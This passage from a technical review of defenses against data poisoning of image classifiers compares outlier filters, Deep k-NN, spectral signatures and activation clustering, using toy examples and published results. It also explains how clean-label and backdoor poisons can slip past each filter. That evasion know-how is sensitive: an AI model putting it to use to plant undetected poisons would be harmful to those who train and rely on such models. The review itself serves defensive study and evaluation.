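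A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of a class's feature vectors and deletes the images outside it. With the usual radial kernel, an image's score depends mainly on how many other images lie near it, so the boundary can follow an irregular shape. The setting ν controls roughly what share of the class falls outside.

Two other filters use the model's errors instead of distances. A loss filter trains a model on the whole dataset and deletes the images that the model fits worst. A self-influence filter deletes the images with the highest self-influence, meaning those the model gets right mainly because it trained on them.

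All of these filters assume that a poison has to differ from the other training points, or it would have no effect on training. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, states this assumption directly. The assumption is reasonable, but a filter works only if the poisons are also more unusual than the clean images on the particular measure it uses.

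### A harmful frog in the normal range

Suppose a network has only two features, so each image is a point on a plane. There are five clean frogs, at (−6, 0), (0, 6), (0, −6), (3, 1) and (3, −1), and five airplanes, at (17, 0), (11, 6), (11, −6), (8, 1) and (8, −1). The classifier draws the straight line that leaves the widest gap on both sides. The nearest frogs are at 3 on the horizontal axis and the nearest airplanes are at 8, so the line is vertical and crosses the axis at 5.5. The attacker's target, an airplane at (6, 0) that is not in the training set, falls on the airplane side.

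The attacker then adds one altered, correctly labeled frog at (5, 0). The widest gap is now between 5 and 8, so the line moves to 6.5 and the model classifies the target as a frog. The table gives the scores that two filters would assign to the six frogs, with the poison included in the centroid.

| Frog | Distance from the frog centroid | Distance along the line between centroids |
|---|---|---|
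| Clean, (−6, 0) | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Clean, (0, 6) | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| Clean, (0, −6) | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| **Poison, (5, 0)** | **4.2** | **4.2** |
| Clean, (3, 1) | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Clean, (3, −1) | 2.4 | 2.2 |

A centroid filter would delete three clean frogs before the poison, and deleting them wouldn't move the line. The slab filter comes closer, but it would still delete the clean frog on the far side first. A loss filter would delete nothing, because the new line puts every training image on the correct side.

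The poison affects this classifier because it lies close to the boundary, whereas the most unusual frogs are too far away to have any effect. The example depends on the frogs being widely scattered compared with the gap between the classes. If every clean frog were within two units of the centroid, a poison at (5, 0) would have the highest score on both measures. How well a filter works therefore depends on the network and the dataset as well as the attack.

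### The same filter on two attacks

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested outlier filters on CIFAR-10 as baselines for their own method. They used two attacks, feature collision (from *Poison Frogs*) and convex polytope, which surrounds the target with poisons. They counted only poison sets that had succeeded against an undefended model, and applied every filter in feature space.

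| Filter | Feature-collision poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped | Convex-polytope poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99.0% |
| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 37.5% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% | 29.9% |
| Random deletion | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% | 33.2% |

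Peri and colleagues call the centroid filter's improvement on the convex polytope attack surprising but don't explain it. The filter deleted a much larger share of the data in that test, which explains only part of the improvement because the classes were also very different in size.

The feature-collision test used 16 sets of 50 poisons. If the poisoned class had its usual 5,000 clean images, a filter that deletes 1% of the class removes about 50 images, the same as the number of poisons in a set. On average, about 25 of the deleted images were poisons, whereas random deletion would have caught fewer than one. The filter was therefore much better than chance at finding poisons, but about half of the images it deleted were clean, and about half of the poisons remained in the dataset.

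The convex polytope test used 102 sets of five poisons, and the model was fine-tuned on only 50 images per class. The 9.1% figure matches a filter that deletes five images from each class, if all five deletions in the poisoned class are poisons and the other 45 come from the 495 clean images. Here too, the filter could delete about as many images from the poisoned class as there were poisons in it. But to be deleted, a poison only had to be farther from the centroid than about 45 clean images, whereas in the feature-collision test it had to be farther out than roughly 99.5% of 5,000. A large class contains more naturally unusual images that can lie farther out than a poison.

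The networks probably mattered as well. The feature-collision test used a modified AlexNet, an old design, which classified about 75% of test images correctly. The eight networks in the convex polytope test averaged about 93%. A more accurate network generally packs each class more tightly, so a poison that sits among another class's images lies well outside its own. The weaker network is closer to the graph-paper example, with scattered frogs and little space between classes. Peri and colleagues didn't vary class size, deletion rate and network separately, so we can't tell from their results how much each one contributed.

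The one-class SVM caught about a fifth of the poisons in both tests, probably because it scores an image by its neighbors. Poisons built for the same target lie near one another, so they can make their region of feature space look populated, and the SVM may include them within its boundary. Against the convex polytope attack, the SVM removed more than twice as many poisons as random deletion but stopped slightly fewer attacks.

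Feature space did hold enough information to find these poisons. Deep k-NN, the method Peri and colleagues proposed, compares an image's label with those of its neighbors in that space, and it caught all but one of the same 1,310.

### Poisons that don't crowd around the target

Feature collision and the convex polytope attack both work by moving poisons toward the target in feature space, a shift that a distance filter can detect. Gradient matching instead optimizes poisons for their effect on the training gradient and does not require them to move toward the target in feature space.

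Geiping and colleagues ran an outlier filter on gradient-matching poisons in CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over six attacks with a perturbation budget of 16 and a poisoning rate of 4%. When the filter deleted 500 images, 248 were poisons, compared with 200 for random deletion. When it deleted 1,000, 467 were poisons, compared with 400 for random deletion.

By these numbers, 2,000 of the 5,000 images in the class were poisons. Deleting 500 images therefore removed about 12% of the poisons and 8% of the clean images, and left more than 1,700 poisons in place. The high poisoning rate made filtering harder because the poisons helped set the centroid, the class average from which the filter measures distance. A smaller attack would distort the centroid less, but nothing in its objective would push the poisons to the edge of the class.

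### Five scores for picking clean images

Besides early loss and self-influence, Zeng and colleagues tested three other scores for picking a clean subset of CIFAR-10. Picking a clean subset means keeping the most normal images in each class, instead of deleting the strangest as an outlier filter does.

One of the three was an image's pixel distance from the average image. Another replaced the average image with one reconstructed by model inversion, which uses the trained model to search for an image representative of the class. A spectral score measured how far an image's features extend along the direction in which the features vary most. The table gives the share of clean images among the 100 chosen from the attacked class. For early loss and self-influence, low values counted as suspicious, whereas an ordinary loss filter flags high values.

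| Score used to choose the images | Flipped labels | *Narcissus* | *Poison Frogs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 83.3% | 90% | 90% |
| Distance from average image | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Distance from reconstructed image | 93.3% | 0% | 72.7% |
| Spectral score | 82.7% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Early loss | 69.0% | 82.0% | 92.4% |
| Self-influence | 72.0% | 88.3% | 91.7% |

None of the scores beat random choice on all three attacks. Both distance scores did well on flipped labels, since an image of one class tends to stand out among images of another. On the two clean-label attacks, pixel distance did exactly as well as random choice. Two ordinary photographs of frogs differ far more than a poisoned photograph differs from its original, so the alteration hardly affects the distance.

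The filter failed most strikingly when it used the reconstructed image as its reference. On *Narcissus*, all 100 of the images it selected as most normal were poisons. The model had trained on images that contained the attack's trigger, so model inversion probably produced a reference image with traces of that trigger, and the images closest to it were the ones the attacker had altered.

An auditor who knew the attack in advance could choose a suitable score, or reverse the ranking from a bad one. Without that knowledge, the small gains are hard to use, because the spectral score was the best of the five on *Narcissus* but worse than chance on *Poison Frogs*, and early loss showed the reverse pattern. Even the best result, 94%, leaves six poisons in a supposedly clean set of 100. Self-influence was also slow. Training the model and computing the scores took about seven hours on one graphics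 card, compared with ten seconds for pixel distance.

### Attacks designed to pass several filters

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied attackers who, unlike those in these tests, were trying to get past a filter. The researchers tested five filters one at a time: centroid distance, the slab filter, training loss, distance to the fifth-nearest neighbor, and a filter that deletes points outside the main directions of variation in the data. Each filter deleted 5% of every class. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it did substantial damage against all five.

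The victim models were linear SVMs, which separate classes with flat boundaries, and the attacker's aim was to raise the error rate on the whole test set. The attacker could add poisons equal to at most 3% of the clean training data, and knew the clean data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters. Their new ones did, on some datasets:

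| Dataset | Clean training examples | Error without poisons | Error with 3% poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam or not) | 4,137 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB (positive or negative review) | 25,000 | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Dogfish (dog or fish) | 1,800 | 1.3% | about 8% |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 0.7% | little change |

On Enron, 3% is about 124 emails. In a test on all ten MNIST digits, the error rose from 7.5% to 13.7% with the loss filter in place and to 15.2% with the centroid filter.

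The attacks exploit a different weakness in each kind of filter. A nearest-neighbor filter flags isolated points, so a group of poisons close together looks normal. The centroid and slab filters are harder to influence with a few points, but they accept anything within a certain distance, and the attacker searches for the most damaging points inside that limit. A loss filter flags points that the trained model fits badly, but a successful attack produces a different model, and the poisons can have a low loss under it. This happened on the graph paper, where the line that misclassified the target fitted every training image.

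This was not a clean-label attack, because the attacker chose both the content and the label of each added point, and Koh and colleagues say that a human expert would not necessarily agree with the labels. Their text poisons were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any grammatical sentence. They also point out that a poison can fool a person but still look like a statistical outlier. For example, the centroid filter caught almost all of the convex polytope poisons.

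The results therefore show that poisons can pass several outlier filters and still damage a model, but not that an attacker could achieve this with slightly altered, correctly labeled photographs. Those two constraints would leave the attacker with fewer options. However, a targeted attack only has to change one prediction, which is much easier than raising the error rate across a test set.

Koh and colleagues doubt that defining "normal" in a more sophisticated way, such as by using a generative model to judge whether an example is realistic, would solve the problem. They argue that for many kinds of data, an attacker could shift the statistics of the training set a long way by adding realistic points, even if the defender had a perfect model of the clean examples.

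### What evading a filter costs the attacker

A filter that an attacker can evade may still be worth using, because evading it means giving up the most damaging poisons. Koh and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They describe the centroid filter as essential, since without some limit on distance, an attacker could change the model almost arbitrarily. Adding the slab filter reduced the damage further. With 1% poisons, it cut the error on Dogfish from 8% to 5%. On the digits 1 and 7, the same amount of poison raised the error to 4% without the slab filter and had little effect with it.

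The nearest-neighbor filter and the filter based on directions of variation barely weakened the attacks, so adding more filters doesn't always weaken attacks further.

The loss filter helped most when the attacker had incomplete knowledge. An earlier version of one attack, which ignored loss, raised the Enron error to only 10.0% against this filter, while the improved version raised it to more than 23%. Even the improved attacks did much less damage when the defender trained differently than the attacker expected, for example by making a single pass through the data instead of finding the exact optimum. The other four filters did not benefit from this mismatch. An attacker could allow for it by choosing poisons with an even lower loss, but that would leave fewer poisons to choose from.

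It is less clear how much these limits would weaken a clean-label attack. Cinà and colleagues categorize more than 70 defenses but list only four adaptive attacks that broke any of them, none against a defense for targeted poisoning. The high detection rate on convex polytope poisons doesn't measure this effect, because the attack was not designed to evade the filter.

In 2017, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang calculated a limit on how much loss any attacker could cause against the centroid and slab filters together. At low poisoning rates, the limit was small for the digits and Dogfish, but they could not give a useful guarantee for Enron or IMDB. Koh and colleagues suspect that Enron and IMDB are easier to attack because they have more dimensions and their classes are harder to separate with a flat boundary. However, the limit applies to the average loss over a test set, and a targeted attack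 can succeed while barely changing that average. On the graph paper, the poison changed the label of the target airplane and left all five training airplanes on the correct side.

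## Checking labels against nearest neighbors in feature space

An outlier filter compares an image labeled "frog" only with other images labeled "frog". Peri and colleagues proposed deep k-NN (k nearest neighbors), which compares the image with the k images closest to it in a deep network's feature space, whatever their class.

### The check step by step

The defender runs every training image through a network and records its feature vector *f*(*x*). For each image, the defender finds the *k* other images with the closest feature vectors, by straight-line distance, and counts their labels. The defender keeps the image if its own label is the most common among those neighbors, or tied for most common, and drops it otherwise. Every count uses the full dataset, so dropping one image doesn't affect the result for another. The model then trains on the images that remain.

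This check can catch the poisoned frog in *Poison Frogs* even though its label is correct, because it compares the label with those of the frog's nearest neighbors in feature space rather than with what the picture shows. Feature collision moves the frog's feature vector in among the airplanes, where most of the nearest neighbors are labeled "airplane", so the defender drops the frog. The attacker can't easily avoid this, because a frog left deep among the other frogs would pass the check but wouldn't pull the decision boundary past the target.

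### How large k has to be

The poisons in one attack lie close together, so if *k* is too small, a poison's *k* nearest neighbors may all be other poisons with the same label.

Suppose there are *n* poisons around the target. Any one of them has *n* − 1 others near it, and in the worst case all of those are closer than any clean image. The remaining *k* − (*n* − 1) neighbors are clean images of the target's class. The defender drops the poison if the clean images are in the majority:

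*k* − (*n* − 1) > *n* − 1, which means *k* > 2(*n* − 1)

Peri and colleagues give the rule as *k* > 2*n*, which is slightly stricter and also holds if the check counts each image as its own neighbor.

The derivation assumes that all the clean neighbors belong to one class. With 5 poisons and *k* = 11, a poison's nearest neighbors could be the other 4 poisons and 7 clean images. If the clean images split 3, 2 and 2 among three classes, the poison's label would still be the most common. Peri and colleagues didn't find this to be a problem in practice, because their features grouped the classes well and a poison's neighborhood usually contained only the base class and the target class.

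Their main test case had ten classes of 50 images, with frogs as the target class and ships as the base class. They replaced 5 of the 50 ships with poisoned ships. In the worst case, a poisoned ship's neighbors are as follows:

- At *k* = 5, there are 4 ships and 1 frog, so the poison stays.
- At *k* = 8, there are 4 of each, and the tie means that the poison stays.
- At *k* = 9, there are 4 ships and 5 frogs, so the defender drops it.
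- At *k* = 50, there are 4 ships and 46 frogs.

A defender doesn't know how many poisons there are but can choose a large *k*. Setting *k* to the class size of 50 would work for up to 25 poisons. But *k* can't be too large, because a clean frog has only 49 other frogs to match it. At *k* = 99, its neighbors could include all 49 of them and all 50 ships, and the defender would wrongly remove it.

The measurements fit this arithmetic fairly well. Peri and colleagues varied *k* on eight network designs and found that the defense came close to its best performance at *k* = 10. Above 50, it stopped every attack on every network. Test accuracy fell slightly once *k* passed 100, and sharply past 200. They recommend setting *k* to between one and two times the number of images per class.

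### The original results

Peri and colleagues tested the check on the same poisons they used to test their outlier filters, setting *k* to the number of images per class. With *k* = 5,000, it removed 799 of the 800 feature-collision poisons and 0.6% of the clean images. With *k* = 50, it removed all 510 convex polytope poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. No attack succeeded after filtering in either test. In the convex polytope test, models fine-tuned on the filtered data averaged 93.9% accuracy, about the same as without a defense.

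Most of the deleted images were clean. In the convex polytope test, the check deleted 4.3% of the 495 clean images, or about 21 for each set of 5 poisons, which is about four clean images for every poison. In the feature-collision test, it deleted 0.6% of the clean images, which would be about 300 for each set of 50 poisons in a full-sized CIFAR-10 training set. These losses are small, but as with label-error detectors, the defender has to delete the flagged images without reviewing them, because a reviewer would probably put the poisons back.

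One of two design choices that favored the check was using features from networks trained only on clean data. In the feature-collision test, the researchers trained the network on clean images, ran the check with it, and only then fine-tuned it on the filtered dataset. The poisons therefore could not change the features used to detect them, whereas the poisons did change the features when Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers. Someone training a first model on scraped images would have to get a network trained on clean data from somewhere else.

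The other is that Peri and colleagues counted only attacks that had succeeded against an undefended model. That makes sense for measuring how many attacks a defense stops, but it probably also raises recall, because these attacks tend to succeed when their poisons end up close to the target in the victim's feature space, where the check can find them.

### Small classes

The check depends on having enough clean images of the target's class near the poisons. Peri and colleagues tested this by reducing the number of images in that class, frogs, while keeping 50 in every other class and setting *k* to 100. The check began to fail when there were fewer than about 35 frog images.

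With 25 frogs, a poisoned ship's 100 nearest neighbors might include all 25 frogs and the 4 other poisons, which are also labeled as ships. The remaining 71 neighbors would be images from farther away. If 21 of those are clean ships, ships and frogs tie at 25 each and the poison stays.

The fix is to copy the images in each small class until the class is as large as the biggest one. Two copies of each of the 25 frogs make 50 frogs, which outnumber the other ships around the poisoned ship even in the worst case, when there are 49 (4 poisons and 45 clean ones). With this step, the defense worked almost perfectly however few frogs there were. Copying also raised the model's test accuracy by 8% when the frog class was very small.

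Peri and colleagues shrank only the target's class. If the poisons' class were small, the defender would copy the poisons along with the clean images, so 5 poisons copied five times would count as 25. An attacker who can choose the base class might therefore prefer a rare one. This follows from the procedure, but Peri and colleagues didn't test it.

### The 2026 retest

Han and colleagues ran Deep k-NN again as a baseline for their own detector, and its recall was much lower. They used transfer learning on CIFAR-10 and assumed the attacker knew the victim's feature extractor. Each attack had 500 poisons, and *k* was again 5,000. Each row of the table averages 20 attacks, and the number of clean images is the total removed minus the poisons found.

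| Attack | Perturbation budget | Poisons found, of 500 | Clean images deleted | Success without defense | Success after Deep k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8 | 34.0 | 187 | 15% | 0% |
| Feature collision | 16 | 85.4 | 188 | 25% | 10% |
| Feature collision | 22 | 115.2 | 188 | 35% | 10% |
| Bullseye polytope | 8 | 64.5 | 187 | 100% | 20% |
| Bullseye polytope | 16 | 175.6 | 188 | 100% | 0% |
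| Bullseye polytope | 22 | 219.2 | 187 | 95% | 10% |

The check found fewer than half of the poisons in every case, yet bullseye polytope, which had succeeded almost every time without it, now mostly failed. The feature-collision results are much weaker evidence that the check helps, since that attack rarely succeeded to begin with. Its success rate fell from 15% to 0%, which is a drop from three successes in 20 attacks to none and could easily be chance.

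The number of clean images that the check deleted hardly changed from one row to the next, staying at about 0.4% of all clean images. These are presumably images that the network always places among images of another class, and the check deletes them whether or not anyone has poisoned the dataset.

### Why removing some of the poisons can be enough

These attacks work better with more poisons. In classes of 50, Aghakhani and colleagues found that bullseye polytope succeeded 28% of the time with 3 poisons, 42.5% with 5, 49.5% with 7 and 57.75% with 10. Attacks usually failed because clean images of the target's true class lay close enough to the target for the model to classify it correctly. The model also assigned some of the poisons to that class. Extra poisons help by outnumbering the clean images nearby, so deleting poisons makes the attack less likely to succeed.

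But using fewer poisons weakens the attack gradually. Halving the number from 10 to 5 lowered the attack's success rate by about 15 percentage points, whereas in the retest, deleting 13% of the poisons at the lowest budget lowered it from 100% to 20%. Something besides the number of poisons must have contributed to the larger drop.

A nearest-neighbor check with poor recall could still weaken the attack almost as much as a good filter if it deletes the most influential poisons. It finds the poisons that lie among images of another class, and those are likely to have the strongest pull on the decision boundary. The poisons it misses are, on average, the ones that moved least in feature space and contribute least to the attack. Testing this explanation would require deleting the same number of poisons at random and comparing the results, but Han and colleagues report no such control.

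Some attacks also fail after almost any change to the dataset. Random deletion, for example, stopped a third of the convex polytope attacks in the 2020 test while removing few of the poisons. In the retest, Meta-Sift, used as a filter, found about as many bullseye polytope poisons as Deep k-NN did at the lowest budget, and the attack's success rate fell to 25%. That could mean both methods happened to find the most important poisons, or that the attack is fragile. Fragility seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, since the attack succeeded in every trial without a defense.

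The retest also included Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 500 images, and the check helped less there. It found 77.7 of 250 poisons, and bullseye polytope's success rate fell from 30% to 20%, or from six attacks in 20 to four. Test accuracy fell from 61.5% to 55.8%. The check deleted only about 143 of almost 100,000 clean images, far too few to explain a drop of nearly six points, so the training runs with and without the defense probably differed in some other way, which makes the small drop in attack success hard to interpret too.

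Removing most of the poisons may not stop every attack. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) examines a backdoor in a system that recognizes spoken commands, where a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to sharply raise the attack's success rate. In that dataset, a filter that removed 99% of the poisons would still leave 54.

### Why recall fell

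The choice of *k* can't explain the low recall. With 500 poisons and *k* = 5,000, a poison has at most 499 other poisons among its neighbors, so at least 4,501 of them are clean images. Any poison in the middle of the target's class would have been heavily outnumbered. The poisons that the check missed must have had plenty of clean neighbors from their own class, at least in the feature space that the check used.

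One reason is that the attacker was allowed smaller changes to each image. Recall rose with the perturbation budget for both attacks, and for bullseye polytope it more than tripled between budgets of 8 and 22. The feature-collision poisons in the 2020 test had no fixed limit on pixel changes, only a penalty for large ones, and each started from an image with a faint overlay of the target, so they can move much farther in feature space. But the budget doesn't fully explain the difference, since the check still missed more than half of the bullseye polytope poisons at a budget of 22.

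For feature collision, it also matters how Han and colleagues counted attacks. They averaged over all 20, most of which had failed without any defense, and the poisons in a failed attack may never have got near the target. This can't explain the bullseye polytope results, because nearly all of those attacks succeeded.

The features could also have differed. Peri and colleagues say theirs came from a clean network, but Han and colleagues don't name the network they used for Deep k-NN. If that network had been trained on the poisons, the training could have moved them back among the class they were labeled as before the check began.

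A poison can also do damage without crossing into the target's class. In the graph-paper example used for the outlier filters, the poisoned frog at (5, 0) shifted the boundary past the target. Its two nearest neighbors are frogs, the next two are airplanes, and however large *k* is, airplanes never outnumber frogs around it. Deep k-NN would keep this poison at every setting. Bullseye polytope leaves room for something similar, because its objective brings only the average of the poisons' feature vectors to the target:

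minimize ‖*f*(*t*) − (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*p*ᵢ)‖²

Some poisons can stay behind in their own class if others go far enough past the target.

*Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024), which compares its own defense with Deep k-NN, also reports that the Deep k-NN check missed most of the poisons while removing many clean images.

### Bullseye polytope against small and large k

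Aghakhani and colleagues tested their attack against the check with a range of *k* values, using classes of 50 images, with frogs as the target class and ships as the base class. They assumed the attacker didn't know about the defense, so the attack was not adaptive. The results are averages over 50 targets and eight victim networks. The "worst case" columns give the number of other poisons and clean frogs among a poisoned ship's *k* nearest neighbors if all the other poisons are closer to it than any frog.

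| *k* | Worst case, 5 poisons | Found, of 5 | Attack success | Worst case, 10 poisons | Found, of 10 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | – | 42.5% | – | – | 57.75% |
| 1 | 1 to 0 | 3.18 | 20.5% | 1 to 0 | 4.30 | 49.25% |
| 4 | 4 to 0 | 3.48 | 14.75% | 4 to 0 | 3.94 | 46.75% |
| 8 | 4 to 4 | 4.77 | 1.25% | 8 to 0 | 5.68 | 31.25% |
| 10 | 4 to 6 | 4.97 | 0% | 9 to 1 | 6.53 | 26.5% |
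| 18 | 4 to 14 | 4.98 | 0% | 9 to 9 | 9.50 | 3.0% |
| 22 | 4 to 18 | 4.98 | 0% | 9 to 13 | 9.91 | 0.25% |

The attack almost never worked once *k* was large enough for frogs to outnumber poisons even when all the other poisons were among a poison's nearest neighbors. This requires a *k* of 9 for five poisons and 19 for ten. Smaller values still caught some poisons, because the other poisons aren't always the nearest neighbors. With 25 poisons, the check again found all of them when *k* reached about twice their number.

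Convex polytope poisons were easier to find than bullseye polytope poisons at small values of *k*. With five poisons and *k* = 1, the convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 37.25% to 6.75%, while bullseye polytope's fell by only about half. This is probably because bullseye polytope poisons lie closer to one another, so a poison's single nearest neighbor is more often another poison.

Raising *k* caused almost no extra loss of clean images. At *k* = 1, the check deleted about 36 of the 500 images, because it removed any ordinary image with one odd neighbor. From *k* = 4 upward, it deleted about 26. About 21 of those 26 were clean, the same number as in the original convex polytope test. The main weakness Aghakhani and colleagues point out is that only about one deleted image in five was a poison, or one in three when there were ten poisons. They call for more precise defenses, since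 each lost image matters more when a class has only 50.

### When poisons outnumber the clean images

Raising *k* works only while there are more clean images to count. If the target's class has fewer images than the attacker has poisons, the clean images of that class can't outnumber the poisons around the target at any value of *k*. Aghakhani and colleagues found that when there were more poisons than images in the target's class, most of the poisons passed the check and the attack still worked.

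They also mention that an attacker who knew about the check could add extra poisons near the existing ones so that clean images wouldn't outnumber them. They didn't test this, but it would break the assumption that most images around the target are clean. The number of poisons needed depends on the size of the target class. Against a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images, the attacker would need about as many poisons as the base class has images, but against a class of 50, about 50 would be enough. The copying fix should help, because it multiplies the clean images in a small target class without multiplying poisons that belong to a full-sized class.

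A target that belongs to no class in the dataset is even harder to protect. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this with ten photographs of flowers, which they tried to get the model to classify as ships. CIFAR-10 has no flower class, so the poisons around a flower are surrounded by scattered images of several other classes rather than a large group of correctly labeled flowers. Setting *k* to 50 completely stopped the attack on ordinary CIFAR-10 targets, but the attack on the flowers still succeeded 66% of the time. Stopping it required *k* above 150 and deleting more than 70 images, 45 of them clean. In the luggage example, a forbidden item of a kind that never appears in the training data would be such a target.

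A defender who discovers the attack later has an advantage, because they can use the misclassified input to search for the poisons. Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues (2026) do this in *PIFC-CLD* to trace bullseye polytope poisons. Their method takes the training images that carry the wrongly predicted label, splits them into two groups by their features, and picks the group closer to the misclassified image. They report 99% precision and 95% recall at their best setting. These results need checking, because their pseudocode picks the more distant group, contrary to their formula, and they report only 36.7% overall accuracy for the poisoned model, whereas this attack normally leaves accuracy almost unchanged.

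### Backdoor poisons among their own class

Peri and colleagues acknowledge that their check relies on feature collision and convex polytope poisons clustering near the target, and that it may work less well against attacks whose poisons don't cluster there. Gradient-matching poisons don't have to move toward the target, and in the retest the check found even fewer of them at every budget.

Most clean-label backdoors are even harder for the check to detect, because the attack doesn't require a bird image with a trigger to lie among trucks in feature space. A network trained on clean images will usually place the image among other birds, since the trigger changes its features only slightly. A network trained on the poisoned dataset has learned to associate the trigger with the label "bird", which makes that placement even more likely. In both cases the image's neighbors share its label, so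 the check keeps it.

The attacks probably differ in how well their poisons would pass this check. The *Narcissus* trigger pushes an image toward its own class, so its poisons should have even more neighbors with a matching label than ordinary images do. The label-consistent attack makes birds harder to recognize, which could place some of them among images of another class. *Wicked Oddities* poisons the birds that look least like other birds, and the check might delete some of those along with equally unusual clean birds. Hidden-trigger backdoors are the most likely to be caught, because their poisons have features similar to those of triggered images from another class. If the network still places those triggered images near their own class, the poisons will be there too, surrounded by images with a different label.

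These are predictions based on how each attack works. Peri and colleagues tested only the two targeted attacks, and Han and colleagues left Deep k-NN out of their backdoor experiments.

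## Spectral signatures and activation clustering

A nearest-neighbor check misses most clean-label backdoor poisons because the network places a bird image with a trigger near other bird images. But a network that has learned to respond to the trigger may represent these images a little differently from clean ones. Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for that difference within a single class.

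Both methods use features from a network trained on the untrusted dataset. Training on the poisons can hide them from a neighbor check by moving their features toward the class they are labeled as. Spectral signatures and activation clustering depend on this training, however, because it teaches the network to respond to the trigger.

### How spectral signatures work

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search each class for the direction in which its feature vectors vary most. The defender trains a network on the whole dataset, records the feature vector *f*(*x*) of every image, and subtracts the class average *c* from each vector in the class. A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, then gives the direction of greatest variation, a vector *v* of length one called the top singular vector. The score of an image is its squared distance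 from the average along that direction:

score(*x*) = ((*f*(*x*) − *c*) · *v*)²

The defender deletes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. A centroid filter measures distance in all directions, so a modest shift is hard to distinguish from the normal variation within the class. But if many poisons have the same trigger, they all shift the same way, which can make the variation in that direction unusually large.

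The defender must set an upper limit on the number of poisons. The method deletes one and a half times that many images from every class, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. With a limit of 500 on CIFAR-10, it deletes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 15% of the training set. At least 7,000 of those 7,500 images are clean.

### When the poisons separate

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the poisons are far enough from the clean images on average. Let *r* be the poisoned share of the class, and let σ² be a limit on how much either group varies in any direction. The condition is

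‖average of clean vectors − average of poisoned vectors‖² ≥ 6σ²/*r*

If the squared distance between the two averages is at least six times the variance limit divided by the poisoned share, then fewer than a share *r* of the clean images exceed some cutoff, and fewer than a share *r* of the poisons fall below it. The required distance grows as poisons become rarer, from 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned to 24.5σ when 1% is.

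Suppose a network has two features. The first is −3 for a perched bird and 3 for a flying one, and the second responds to a trigger. A class has 36 clean birds, nine at each of the points (−3, −1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 1). The attacker adds four poisoned birds, one starting from each point, and the trigger shifts all four by the same amount along the second feature.

| Images in the class | Shift | Variance along "perched or flying" | Variance along "trigger" | Scores of clean birds | Scores of poisons |
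|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 clean, 4 poisoned | 12 | 9 | 13.96 | 0.04 or 4.84 | 96.04 or 139.24 |
| 36 clean, 4 poisoned | 8 | 9 | 6.76 | 9 | 9 |
| 396 clean, 4 poisoned | 12 | 9 | 2.43 | 9 | 9 |

In the first case, the trigger causes more variation than anything else in the class, so the method measures along the trigger feature and the poisons stand out. In the second, the birds differ more in whether they are flying, so the method measures along that feature and gives all 40 images the same score. The poisons would still be easy to see on a graph of the trigger feature, where they are at 7 and 9 and every clean bird is at −1 or 1. The third case has the same four poisons as the first in a class ten times as large, where they contribute too little variation to set the direction of measurement.

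The condition is stricter than necessary. It requires a shift of about 23 in the first case, where 12 was enough. Tran and colleagues say they did not try to find the best constant.

### The original results

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with dirty-label backdoors. They added 250 or 500 images with a small trigger (a single pixel, an X or an L) to a class of 5,000. In the eight main attacks with 500 poisons, the backdoor worked on 90% to nearly 100% of triggered test images, and the filter left at most seven poisons in the dataset. After retraining, the backdoor's success rate was within one percentage point of the rate at which a clean model makes the same mistake.

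The filter missed the most poisons when the backdoor was weak. With 250 poisons, a gray pixel on airplanes labeled "bird" gave a 74% success rate, and 57 poisons survived the filter. A brown pixel on cars labeled "cat" gave 83%, and 24 survived. When the success rate was 97% or higher, at most four survived. This fits the theory, since a network that relies less on the trigger should represent it less strongly. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also gives single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10 as a case where poisoned and clean features don't separate well. After retraining, the success rates of both weak backdoors fell to 2% or less, so the missed poisons did little harm.

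The full results in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) show that at most 23 of 500 poisons survived the filter on a second network design, VGG. The filter also removed every poison from a more varied class called "pets", which combined cats and dogs and had poisoned automobiles added to it.

The calculation found the poisons when run on feature vectors, but not when run on raw pixels. In one test, adding 500 poisoned car images to the cat class raised the largest singular value of the feature vectors, which measures variation along the top direction, from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

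### Splitting each class in two

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for a second group directly. They record the output of the network's last hidden layer for each image and compress it to ten numbers, because distances are less informative in high dimensions. They then use k-means to split each class into two clusters, grouping points so that they lie close to their cluster's average.

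K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender needs a way to tell whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three:

- **Cluster size.** When 15% of a class was poisoned, the smaller cluster usually contained 15% of the images. Clean classes split more evenly, at worst 30% to 70%. A defender who expects few poisons can flag a cluster that is small enough.
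- **Silhouette score.** This compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other one. It is close to 1 for two compact, distant clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. Clean classes scored 0.07 to 0.11 and poisoned ones 0.09 to 0.33, so no single cutoff separated them perfectly.
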